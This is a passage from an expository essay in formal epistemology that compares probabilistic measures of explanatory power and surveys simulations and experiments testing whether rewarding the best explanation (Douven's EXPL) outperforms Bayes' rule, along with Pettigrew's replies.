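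Schupbach and Sprenger object to Good's and Popper's measures with an example about Einstein, who explained Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid, by the impact of atoms. If we add to the evidence the irrelevant fact that the American green tree frog mates from mid-April to mid-August, Einstein's hypothesis explains the combined evidence exactly as well as it explains the motion alone, on both measures. This is because the added fact multiplies P(e | h) and P(e) by the same amount, which leaves their ratio unchanged. On Schupbach and Sprenger's own measure, the hypothesis's explanatory power falls toward zero when the fact is added.

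Good's measure has a natural defence here. If we measure surprise by the negative logarithm of probability, as information theorists do, Good's formula gives the amount of surprise that the hypothesis removes. The frogs add surprise that the hypothesis about atoms does not remove, so the total removed stays the same. Schupbach and Sprenger's objection is convincing if explanatory power should reflect how well a hypothesis accounts for the evidence as a whole, but less so if it should reflect how much surprise the hypothesis removes.

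Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori (2012) accept that adding irrelevant evidence should reduce positive explanatory power, but not that it should make negative power less negative. Otherwise, they argue, anyone could make a bad explanation look less bad by adding irrelevant facts. When h raises the probability of e, their measure is [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [1 − P(e)], or the share of the doubt about e that h removes. When h lowers the probability of e, they divide the same difference by P(e).

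The urn example shows how the four measures differ. Suppose someone also tosses a fair coin, it lands heads, and we add this result to the evidence.

| Measure | H1, violet | H1, violet and heads | H2, violet | H2, violet and heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schupbach and Sprenger | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Crupi and Tentori | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Good | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
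| Popper | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Schupbach and Sprenger (2014), in *Explanatory Power and Explanatory Justice*, reply that the dilution is harmless. If a coin lands tails ten times in a row, "the coin is fair" is a bad explanation of that run, and it remains equally bad however many other facts we mention. Only its power over the larger body of evidence changes. If we add a thousand statements about rolls of fair dice, the hypothesis is irrelevant to nearly all of the evidence, so its power should be close to zero, though it never becomes positive.

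They also argue that Crupi and Tentori's position has an awkward consequence. Both sides agree that negative power over a claim is positive power over its negation. On Crupi and Tentori's measure, H1 then explains "the ball is violet or the coin landed heads" as well as it explains "the ball is violet", with a power of 1/3 in each case. Adding an irrelevant alternative to a claim should reduce H1's power over it, and on Schupbach and Sprenger's measure the power falls to 1/4. This is a good reason to treat positive and negative power alike, although Schupbach and Sprenger concede that intuitions about such cases are hard to come by.

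This dispute matters less for IBE than one might expect, because people usually compare explanations of the same evidence. In that case, all four measures give the same ranking, and the hypothesis with the highest likelihood always has the most explanatory power.

### What these measures leave out

In *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, Roche and Sober (2022) argue that no such measure captures how good an explanation is. Their argument covers any purely probabilistic measure that gives h1 more power than h2 whenever e is more probable given h1 than given h2, and less probable given not-h1 than given not-h2. All four measures above do this.

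One of their examples is a broken window. "You threw a baseball, which hit it at 65 mph" seems a better explanation than "a baseball hit it at 65 mph", because it traces the causes further back. But once we know that the ball hit the window at that speed, learning that you threw it doesn't make the damage more probable, so none of the measures can rank the longer explanation higher.

In another example, smoking and asbestos each raise the risk of lung cancer, but someone exposed to both has a lower risk than someone exposed to only one, because each partly inhibits the other. Jones was exposed to both and has lung cancer. An explanation that mentions both exposures is more complete than one that mentions only smoking, but the measures assign it less explanatory power because it makes the cancer less probable.

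The measures can also give a high score to something that explains nothing. A broken window may be better evidence that a ball hit it than the fact that someone threw a ball, since many throws miss, but the breakage doesn't explain the impact. Schupbach and Sprenger avoid this result by restricting their measure to potential explanations. Roche and Sober object that a good measure should give non-explanations a low score without a special restriction. This seems too demanding, since Schupbach and Sprenger set out to grade explanations, not to identify them. But the restriction doesn't help with the baseball and Jones examples, where all the hypotheses are explanations.

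Roche and Sober's last problem concerns irrelevant additions to the hypothesis. In an example from Henry Kyburg, someone explains why some salt dissolved by saying that a dissolving spell had been cast on it. Adding an irrelevant spell to the chemical explanation should sometimes make the explanation worse, but under condition 3 the addition never reduces explanatory power. The same is true of the measures of Good, Popper, and Crupi and Tentori.

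Schupbach and Sprenger never claimed to capture every sense of explanatory power, so they can accept much of this. The baseball example concerns how much an explanation helps us understand, which is closer to Lipton's loveliness than to surprise. Roche and Sober say that their argument is not about inference. The longer story about the baseball entails the shorter one, so it cannot be more probable, and ignoring the extra detail does not make a measure a worse guide to truth. The spell is a more serious problem for inference, because it lowers the probability of the explanation without changing its explanatory power.

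### How often is the most powerful explanation true?

A hypothesis can have maximum power and still be almost certainly false. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a magician has swapped the three-ball urn for one with only violet balls. That hypothesis entails a violet draw, so its power is 1, but after the draw its probability is only about 0.002. Power does not measure how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand, so someone who always chose the most powerful explanation would ignore that plausibility.

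Schupbach used computer simulations, based on earlier ones by David Glass, to measure how much this reduces accuracy. In each run, the computer assigned a prior and a likelihood to each of two to ten rival hypotheses, then picked the true one at random, weighted by the priors. The evidence then occurred with a probability equal to the true hypothesis's likelihood. If it occurred, the computer checked whether the hypothesis with the most explanatory power was true, and whether the most probable one was. Schupbach ran this a million times for each number of hypotheses. He also ran a version with a "catch-all" hypothesis, which stood for explanations nobody had thought of and could be true, but which neither method could choose.

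Choosing the hypothesis with the most explanatory power was on average only about three percentage points less accurate than choosing the most probable one. It found the truth 96% as often as the other method when there were two hypotheses, and 85% as often when there were ten. Including the catch-all hypothesis made both methods much less accurate but hardly changed how they compared.

These results depend on how Schupbach chose the priors. He drew them from a bell curve so that the rivals would usually be about equally plausible, reasoning that people rely on explanatory power alone only when no rival is much more plausible than the others. A geologist, for example, doesn't consider whether ancient extraterrestrials bent the bedrock. This may well be how people usually reason, but similar priors also make it fairly safe to ignore them. If two hypotheses instead have priors of 0.9 and 0.1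 and likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.6, the second is the more powerful explanation, but it has only about a 12% chance of being true given the evidence.

In the simulations so far, the Bayesian's priors exactly matched the true chances. Schupbach next added random errors to the priors in the two-hypothesis case. The errors made the Bayesian less accurate but did not affect the method of choosing the most powerful explanation, which does not use priors. Even fairly modest errors made that method more accurate than the Bayesian, although the Bayesian always did better than chance.

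This is an advantage for people who have little idea how plausible their hypotheses are. It is not an advantage over Bayes' rule itself, because a Bayesian who distrusts her priors can set them equal, and the most probable hypothesis will then also be the most powerful one. The simulations support Lipton's view that explanatory thinking is a useful shortcut, at least when people have already set aside the implausible hypotheses. They test only which hypothesis people should choose, not what credence they should have in it.

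### How people judge explanations

In *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach (2010) tested which measure best matches people's judgments. He interviewed 26 students at the University of Pittsburgh one at a time. Each saw two urns, A with 30 black and 10 white balls and B with 15 black and 25 white. Schupbach secretly chose an urn by tossing a fair coin and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, the student rated how well each urn explained all the draws so far, on a line from "extremely poor" to "extremely good", and estimated the probability of each urn. This produced 520 ratings.

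Schupbach put the ratings and the measures on the same scale from −1 to 1 and calculated the average gap between them, once with the students' own probabilities and once with the objective ones. A positive gap means the students' ratings were higher on average than the measure's values. Schupbach and Sprenger later added Crupi and Tentori's measure to the comparison.

| Measure | Average gap, students' probabilities | Average gap, objective probabilities |
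|---|---|---|
| Schupbach and Sprenger | −0.015 | 0.071 |
| Popper | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Good (best-fitting rescaled version) | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Crupi and Tentori | 0.237 | 0.208 |

Schupbach and Sprenger's measure did best on this test, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average gap near zero. When Schupbach instead measured the overall distance between scores and ratings, their measure still beat Popper's with the students' own probabilities, but Popper's came closer for both urns with the objective probabilities. The experiment is stronger evidence against Crupi and Tentori's measure than for favoring Schupbach and Sprenger's over Popper's.

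A larger study suggests that people judge explanations without much regard to priors. Colombo, Postma-Nilsenová and Sprenger (2016), in *Explanatory Judgment, Probability, and Abductive Inference*, gave 671 students short stories about urns, a footballer's knee treatment or the taxis in an unfamiliar city. The researchers varied a hypothesis's prior probability and how strongly the evidence supported it. Students then rated the hypothesis as an explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 2 when the evidence counted strongly against the hypothesis and between 4.5 and 5 when the evidence supported it. Changing the prior from 0.25 to 0.75 made no significant difference.

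This fits the idea that explanatory power is separate from prior plausibility. But the prior also had no significant effect on the students' ratings of how probable, well confirmed and true the hypothesis was, and it should have affected those. The students may have neglected the priors throughout, a common error in reasoning about probability.

### Do explanations affect people's credences?

Douven and Schupbach reanalysed the Pittsburgh data in two studies published in 2015, this time to predict the students' credences. If the students had followed Bayes' rule, their credence in urn A after each draw would have equalled its objective probability. In one of these studies, *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, the objective probabilities alone accounted for 83% of the variation in the credences. Adding the students' ratings of the two explanations raised this to 90%, an improvement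 far too large to result merely from having more predictors.

They then replaced the ratings with scores calculated from the objective probabilities. One rescaled version of Good's measure improved the predictions most, to 86%, and Popper's came next, with 85%. Schupbach and Sprenger's measure improved them least, to 84%, even though it had matched the ratings best on average.

Both results have other possible explanations. The same student gave the rating and the credence within moments of each other, so someone who overestimated the evidence for urn A would probably have set both too high. The calculated scores avoid this problem, but because each urn had a prior of 1/2, P(e | h) / P(e) is always twice the posterior. Good's and Popper's scores for the draws so far therefore contain no information beyond the objective probability. Adding them to a model that otherwise fits a straight line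 allows it to fit a curve, so the improvement may show only that people's credences do not rise linearly with the objective probabilities.

Other experiments make it more plausible that explanations influence credences directly. Douven describes work by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that mock jurors were more likely to judge a defendant guilty if they heard the evidence in an order that made it easy to build a story of the crime. In a 2012 study by Bes and colleagues, participants learned both the correlations and the causal relations among three variables, but based their probability judgments only on the causal relations. Costello and Watts have used memory limits to explain other departures from Bayesian norms, but Douven argues that these limits cannot explain the departure in the urn data.

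Together, these studies make it likely that people often give explanation more weight than Bayes' rule allows. This counts against Bayes' rule as a description of how people reason, but not as a norm. People also neglect base rates, and few would conclude that they should. Explanation can also mislead. In a 1991 review of earlier experiments, Derek Koehler found that merely imagining a hypothesis to be true and using it to explain the evidence makes people more confident in it. Douven therefore asks whether the influence of explanation is a bias or a benefit. Answering that requires comparing how accurate credences become under different rules.

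## Does rewarding the best explanation ever beat Bayes' rule?

Douven (2022), in *The Art of Abduction*, argues that no update rule is best everywhere, and that rules that reward the best explanation, like EXPL, do better than Bayes' rule in some settings. He judges a rule by how well it helps people reach their goals in their circumstances, an approach psychologists call ecological rationality. If Bayesians claim that everyone should always follow Bayes' rule, one setting in which another rule does better is enough to refute them, so he doesn't have to show that EXPL is usually better. His evidence comes from computer simulations.

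### Tossing coins

In the basic simulation, which Douven first ran in 2013 and later repeated, a coin has one of eleven biases (chances of landing heads), from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two agents start with equal credence in each bias. After each toss, one updates by Bayes' rule and the other by EXPL with c = 0.05, giving the bonus to the bias closest to the proportion of heads so far. For each bias, Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses. He recorded when each agent's credence in the true bias first passed 0.9, and when it passed 0.9 and stayed there.

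EXPL was usually faster on both measures. For a coin that always lands heads, it took 14 tosses, compared with 23 for Bayes' rule. For most other biases, EXPL typically needed about 100 tosses and Bayes' rule many more.

EXPL often gives its bonus to a false hypothesis. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the true hypothesis gets the bonus only if exactly five tosses landed heads, so the risk of rewarding a false one is about 75%. This risk shrinks as the tosses accumulate. For a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads, it is about 17% after 100 tosses and below 0.01% after 1,000.

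Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between credences and truth values (1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. Averaged over all 500 tosses, EXPL scored slightly worse than Bayes' rule for most biases, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a later comparison, Douven checked the scores at five points in sequences of 1,000 tosses. EXPL scored better more often, but only by a little, and when Bayes' rule scored better, it was by a lot.

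The three-ball urn, with H1 at 2/3 under Bayes' rule and 13/18 under EXPL, shows how this can happen.

| Brier score after a violet ball | H1 is true (probability 2/3) | H2 is true (probability 1/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| EXPL | 0.154 | 1.043 | 0.451 |

EXPL is more accurate two times out of three, but its losses are larger than its gains, so it does worse on average.

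Douven thinks it can be reasonable to prefer being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew disagrees, and compares this to taking a drug that is equally likely to relieve a condition very slightly, relieve it slightly, or make it far worse. Nobody should take the drug, even though it helps in most cases.

Pettigrew also doubts that speed, as Douven measures it, is worth much. He describes a rule for draws from an urn of ten balls that changes no credences until the tenth draw. It then assigns a credence of 1 to the mixture that matches the draws exactly, and never changes again. If this rule ever finds the truth, it does so at the tenth draw, so its most likely time of success is earlier than that of EXPL or Bayes' rule. But the rule is terrible because it often settles permanently on a falsehood. So speed has to be weighed against error, as Douven accepts.

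### What a prior expects

Pettigrew's main reply is a set of theorems. The first, which Brown published in 1976, concerns someone who will learn some evidence and then choose the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average value weighted by her new credences. Given her prior credences, she expects Bayes' rule to lead to decisions at least as good as those from any other rule, and better ones if the other rule might lead her to a worse choice.

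The proof uses the fact that, for each thing she might learn, her Bayesian posterior is her prior restricted to the possibilities in which she learns it. The act that looks best after she learns it is therefore the one that was already best for those possibilities according to her prior. Since this holds for everything she might learn, no other rule can have a higher average.

Suppose someone offers a ticket for $7 after a violet draw, and the ticket pays $10 if H1 is true. An agent who follows Bayes' rule values the ticket at $6.67 and refuses it, while an agent who follows EXPL values it at $7.22, buys it, and loses 33 cents on average. Pettigrew extends the theorem to a lifetime of decisions, assuming that the agent's evidence at each time tells her which decision she faces.

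Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a similar theorem about accuracy in 2006. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, Bayes' rule has higher expected accuracy, calculated from the prior, than any rule that departs from it. A measure is strictly proper if any coherent set of credences has higher expected accuracy, calculated from those credences, than any other set. The Brier score is strictly proper. Pettigrew's version adds up accuracy over time and lets a person weight some moments more than others. Someone who wants accurate credences soon can give nearly all the weight to the next few days, and Bayes' rule will still have the highest expected accuracy given her prior.

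Douven objects that such arguments concern expected accuracy, but we want actual accuracy. The agent also calculates that expectation using the credences she is about to give up. He cites a survey of 125 academics about prostate cancer screening, which found no correlation between how well their credences followed Bayesian principles and how accurate those credences were. Pettigrew answers that people care about expected results because they care about actual ones. Someone with a headache takes the painkiller she expects to work best, since she can't know in advance which one will. This reply seems right about how to choose a rule, but choosing this way does not guarantee good results for someone whose prior is badly wrong.

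Douven's other objection is that people can reasonably measure accuracy in different ways depending on their practical concerns. According to Davey's review of *The Art of Abduction*, Douven accepts a case for proper scores when we want other people to reveal their credences, but denies that we must use them to assess our own. The theorem fails without a proper score, but improper scores can be hard to accept. For example, if we added up the plain gaps instead of the squared ones, the best credence in H1 after a single violet ball would be 1, even though H1 is false a third of the time.

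R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew proved the last theorem, which doesn't use expectations, and Michael Nielsen later corrected and improved it. If someone combines a prior with a non-Bayesian rule, there is another prior which, combined with Bayes' rule, has greater total accuracy whatever happens. No alternative has greater total accuracy in every possible case than a prior combined with Bayes' rule. The argument therefore also applies to people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer an option that is better in every possible case.

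In the urn example, we can add the Brier scores from before and after the draw, using credences in all four combinations of urn and colour. With the ordinary prior, EXPL scores 0.765 if the ball has the urn's majority colour and 1.988 if it doesn't. A Bayesian whose credence in H1 given violet, and in H2 given green, is 19/27 from the start scores 0.763 and 1.986. She does better either way, but her prior breaks the Principal Principle, since it gives a violet draw from H1 a probability of 19/27 instead of 2/3. A defender of EXPL can fairly reject that prior. But the ordinary prior with Bayes' rule satisfies the principle, and no alternative beats it in every case.

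### Doctors who treat at 90%

Speed matters more when delay is harmful, so Douven built a simulation of doctors in intensive care. Each patient's condition has eleven possible values, which work like the biases of the coin, and one test result arrives per unit of time, for up to 100 units. The probability of death rises over time, but the right treatment lowers it and a wrong one raises it. Doctors treat a patient as soon as their credence in one diagnosis passes 0.9.

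Each run began with 200 doctors. Fifty used Bayes' rule, 50 used EXPL, and the rest used one of two related rules whose bonuses depend on Good's or Popper's measure of explanatory power. Each non-Bayesian had a random value of c between 0 and 0.25. After every doctor had treated 100 patients, the program kept the half whose patients had the best survival rates and added a copy of each. It repeated this for 100 generations, and Douven did 100 runs.

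The Bayesians died out every time. EXPL finished with the most users, whose bonus averaged about 0.01. Larger bonuses were harmful. In the first generations, when the bonus averaged about 0.125, EXPL users did worse than the Bayesians, and in some runs they died out first. The surviving rules differed little, with about 87.3% of patients surviving under EXPL, 87.2% under Popper's rule and 87.1% under Good's. When Douven changed how the risk of death grows over time, Popper's rule came first and EXPL second, but the Bayesians still died out.

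This result is consistent with the theorem on decisions, because the theorem assumes that people choose by expected utility, whereas these doctors act at a fixed threshold. Douven suggests supposing that treatment has the higher expected utility exactly when a doctor's credence reaches 0.9, but that does not fit the way his model calculates survival. In his own illustration, the right treatment halves the probability of death and a wrong one moves it halfway to 1. If a patient's probability of death is 0.6 when the doctor can no longer wait, the right treatment would reduce it to 0.3 and a wrong one would raise it to 0.8. A doctor with a credence of 0.8 in her diagnosis could lower it to (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 by treating, but she does not treat because her credence is below 0.9. She should treat this patient whenever her credence is above 0.4. If the patient's probability of death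 were only 0.05, she should treat only when her credence is above 0.95.

A Bayesian who was free to set her own threshold would do no worse on average than an EXPL doctor, provided that her prior and likelihoods matched the true chances and she knew the effects of delay and treatment. An EXPL doctor decides when to treat using only the test results so far, so the Bayesian could work out what that doctor would do and do the same, except where she expected another choice to save more lives. This would take a lot of calculation, and real doctors may need a simpler policy.

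Even among simple policies, Douven's comparison is uneven because the bonus could adapt over the generations while the threshold stayed fixed. A small bonus gets a doctor to the 0.9 threshold sooner, much as lowering the threshold would, so EXPL may have won because 0.9 was too strict. Letting the Bayesians' threshold evolve would test this. Douven defends the fixed threshold by citing research on how physicians decide, but he notes that in the most successful models from one of those studies, the threshold depended on the expected utility of treatment.

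Pettigrew makes the same objection to a game in which players must raise a hand when their credence in a hypothesis passes 0.9. In his simplified version, a player who raises a hand gains a point if the hypothesis is true and loses one if it is false. A Bayesian would choose to raise her hand at any credence above 0.5, so losing under the 0.9 rule would not count against how she updates.

### Groups that average their credences

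*Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (Douven and Wenmackers 2017) compares the two rules in groups. Every member tosses a coin with the same unknown bias and updates on the results. Each member then averages their credences with those of everyone whose credences are close enough to their own, and the cycle repeats. Douven and Wenmackers tried bonuses for the best explanation from 0 to 1 and different standards of closeness. One combination of bonus and closeness had a better average Brier score than Bayes' rule with any standard of closeness, for every bias from 0.2 to 0.8. They concluded that inference to the best explanation does better in groups by every desirable criterion.

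Pettigrew replies that averaging is not a Bayesian way to learn from other people. Suppose two people have separate copies of the same three-ball urn and each draws a violet ball. Each then has a credence of 2/3 in H1, so their average is also 2/3. But a Bayesian who learns of both draws should have a credence of 4/5, because the second ball is further evidence. Averaging leaves the group too cautious because it doesn't count this extra evidence, and a bonus can partly correct for that. The simulation therefore compares two ways of compensating for a non-Bayesian step, and it doesn't show that a group of thorough Bayesians would lose.

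Douven and Wenmackers could answer that working out everyone else's evidence is too demanding. As a shortcut, Pettigrew suggests taking the geometric mean of the credences and normalising. That works if the credences cover the draws as well as the hypotheses. With credences in the hypotheses alone, the geometric mean in the urn example is still 2/3. When people start with equal priors and have independent evidence, they should multiply their credences and normalise, which gives 4/5 and is no harder than averaging. In later rounds they would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

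### Uncertain evidence

Bayes' rule applies when someone becomes certain of her evidence. When the evidence is uncertain, such as a glimpse in poor light, Bayesians often use Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of the rule. If the glimpse leaves her 80% sure that a coin landed heads, her new credence in a hypothesis is 0.8 times her old credence in it given heads, plus 0.2 times her old credence in it given tails. Trpin and Pellert (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, added a bonus of 0.1 to both parts and compared the resulting rule with Jeffrey's in 55,000 simulations, using the same eleven biases, five kinds of lighting and up to 1,500 tosses.

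| | Jeffrey's rule | Version with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First credence above 0.95 was in the true bias | 16% | 49% |
| First credence above 0.95 was in a false bias | 24% | 30% |
| No credence passed 0.95 | 60% | 20% |
| Average Brier score after 100 tosses | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average Brier score after 1,000 tosses | 1.06 | 0.02 |

The bonus made false conclusions somewhat more common but true ones three times as common. Jeffrey's rule even became less accurate as the tosses accumulated. Trpin and Pellert explain why with an agent who watches a coin that always lands heads but is only 80% sure of heads each time. After about 15 tosses, she expects heads with a probability of about 0.8. Being 80% sure that the next toss landed heads then matches what she already expected, so she stops learning, and her credence in the true bias stays near 0.3.

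This is a real problem for Jeffrey's rule when people use it this way, but a Bayesian can avoid it. The simulation sets the agent's final credence in heads at 0.8, whatever she expected beforehand. If 0.8 is instead the reliability of the glimpse, an agent who already gave heads a probability of 0.8 should end up about 94% sure of it, and she would keep learning about the coin. The set-up also favours the bonus. The agents are always more confident in the actual result, so their best guess is never wrong. The bonus depends on those guesses, so it uses a perfect record of the tosses, while Jeffrey's rule uses only the agents' uncertain credences.

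Dellsén and Trpin, in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, assume more realistically that an agent who is 60% confident in a result is wrong 40% of the time. They compare three rules for believing a hypothesis outright. The first uses all the evidence, and the second ignores whatever is uncertain. Under the third, more cautious rule, the agent infers only what follows from the best explanation no matter how much of the uncertain evidence is included. If the best explanation is a two-headed coin without the uncertain tosses and a fair coin with them, the agent infers only that the coin is one or the other. The scoring gives less credit for such vague conclusions. The cautious rule usually did best with seven or eleven hypotheses, but the other rules often beat it with three. None of the rules is Bayesian, so the study does not test Bayes' rule, but it supports Douven's view that the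 best way to infer an explanation depends on the setting.

### Knowing which rule to use

De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, compared several explanation-based rules with Bayes' rule on a model of asset prices in which traders follow different strategies. The task was to estimate two features of one strategy, starting with equal priors on 289 possible combinations. The explanation-based rules gave every hypothesis credit for how well it explained the prices, rather than giving a bonus to just one. One of these rules did best in 15 of 20 scenarios but sometimes came last. Bayes' rule did best in three.

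With equal priors, the winning rule amounts to squaring each likelihood before normalising, which counts the same evidence twice. This is usually overconfident. But De Pretis and colleagues gave every rule the outcome that was most probable on the true hypothesis, rather than drawing the evidence at random. This made the evidence less misleading than usual, which favours a bolder rule. Even then, all the rules ranked the same hypothesis first in each case, and it was the true one in only two cases out of ten.

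De Pretis and colleagues add that people normally cannot tell beforehand which rule will perform well. Davey, reviewing Douven's *The Art of Abduction*, likewise argues that if the right rule depends on the context, people need to know which context they are in, and doubts that they can know this in advance outside contrived examples. Mohammadian, in another review of the book, thinks Douven's case against the universal authority of Bayes' rule succeeds but finds little guidance on when to use which rule. He adds that Douven says too little about what makes an explanation the best one. In the coin simulations, the best explanation is the one that fits the data most closely, and virtues such as simplicity and unification play no part.

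Davey's question is especially difficult for Douven because a Bayesian can use the same knowledge. A Bayesian doctor can treat at a lower credence if she knows that delay is deadly, and adjust her likelihoods if she knows that her evidence is unusually reliable. Someone who knows neither has no evident reason to choose a bonus of 0.01 over zero or over 0.1, which did much worse among the simulated doctors.

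Douven's best answer is that people need not know why a rule works, since trial and error can adjust the bonus, as selection did in his simulation. This could explain how explanatory habits arose and why they often serve people well. But trial and error requires many similar cases with clear feedback, and it could also adjust a Bayesian's threshold for acting. Douven concedes that EXPL is no easier to apply than Bayes' rule, because it requires slightly more calculation. He suggests that people may instead approximate EXPL with informal shortcuts, but his simulations do not test whether those would do better than informal approximations of Bayes' rule.
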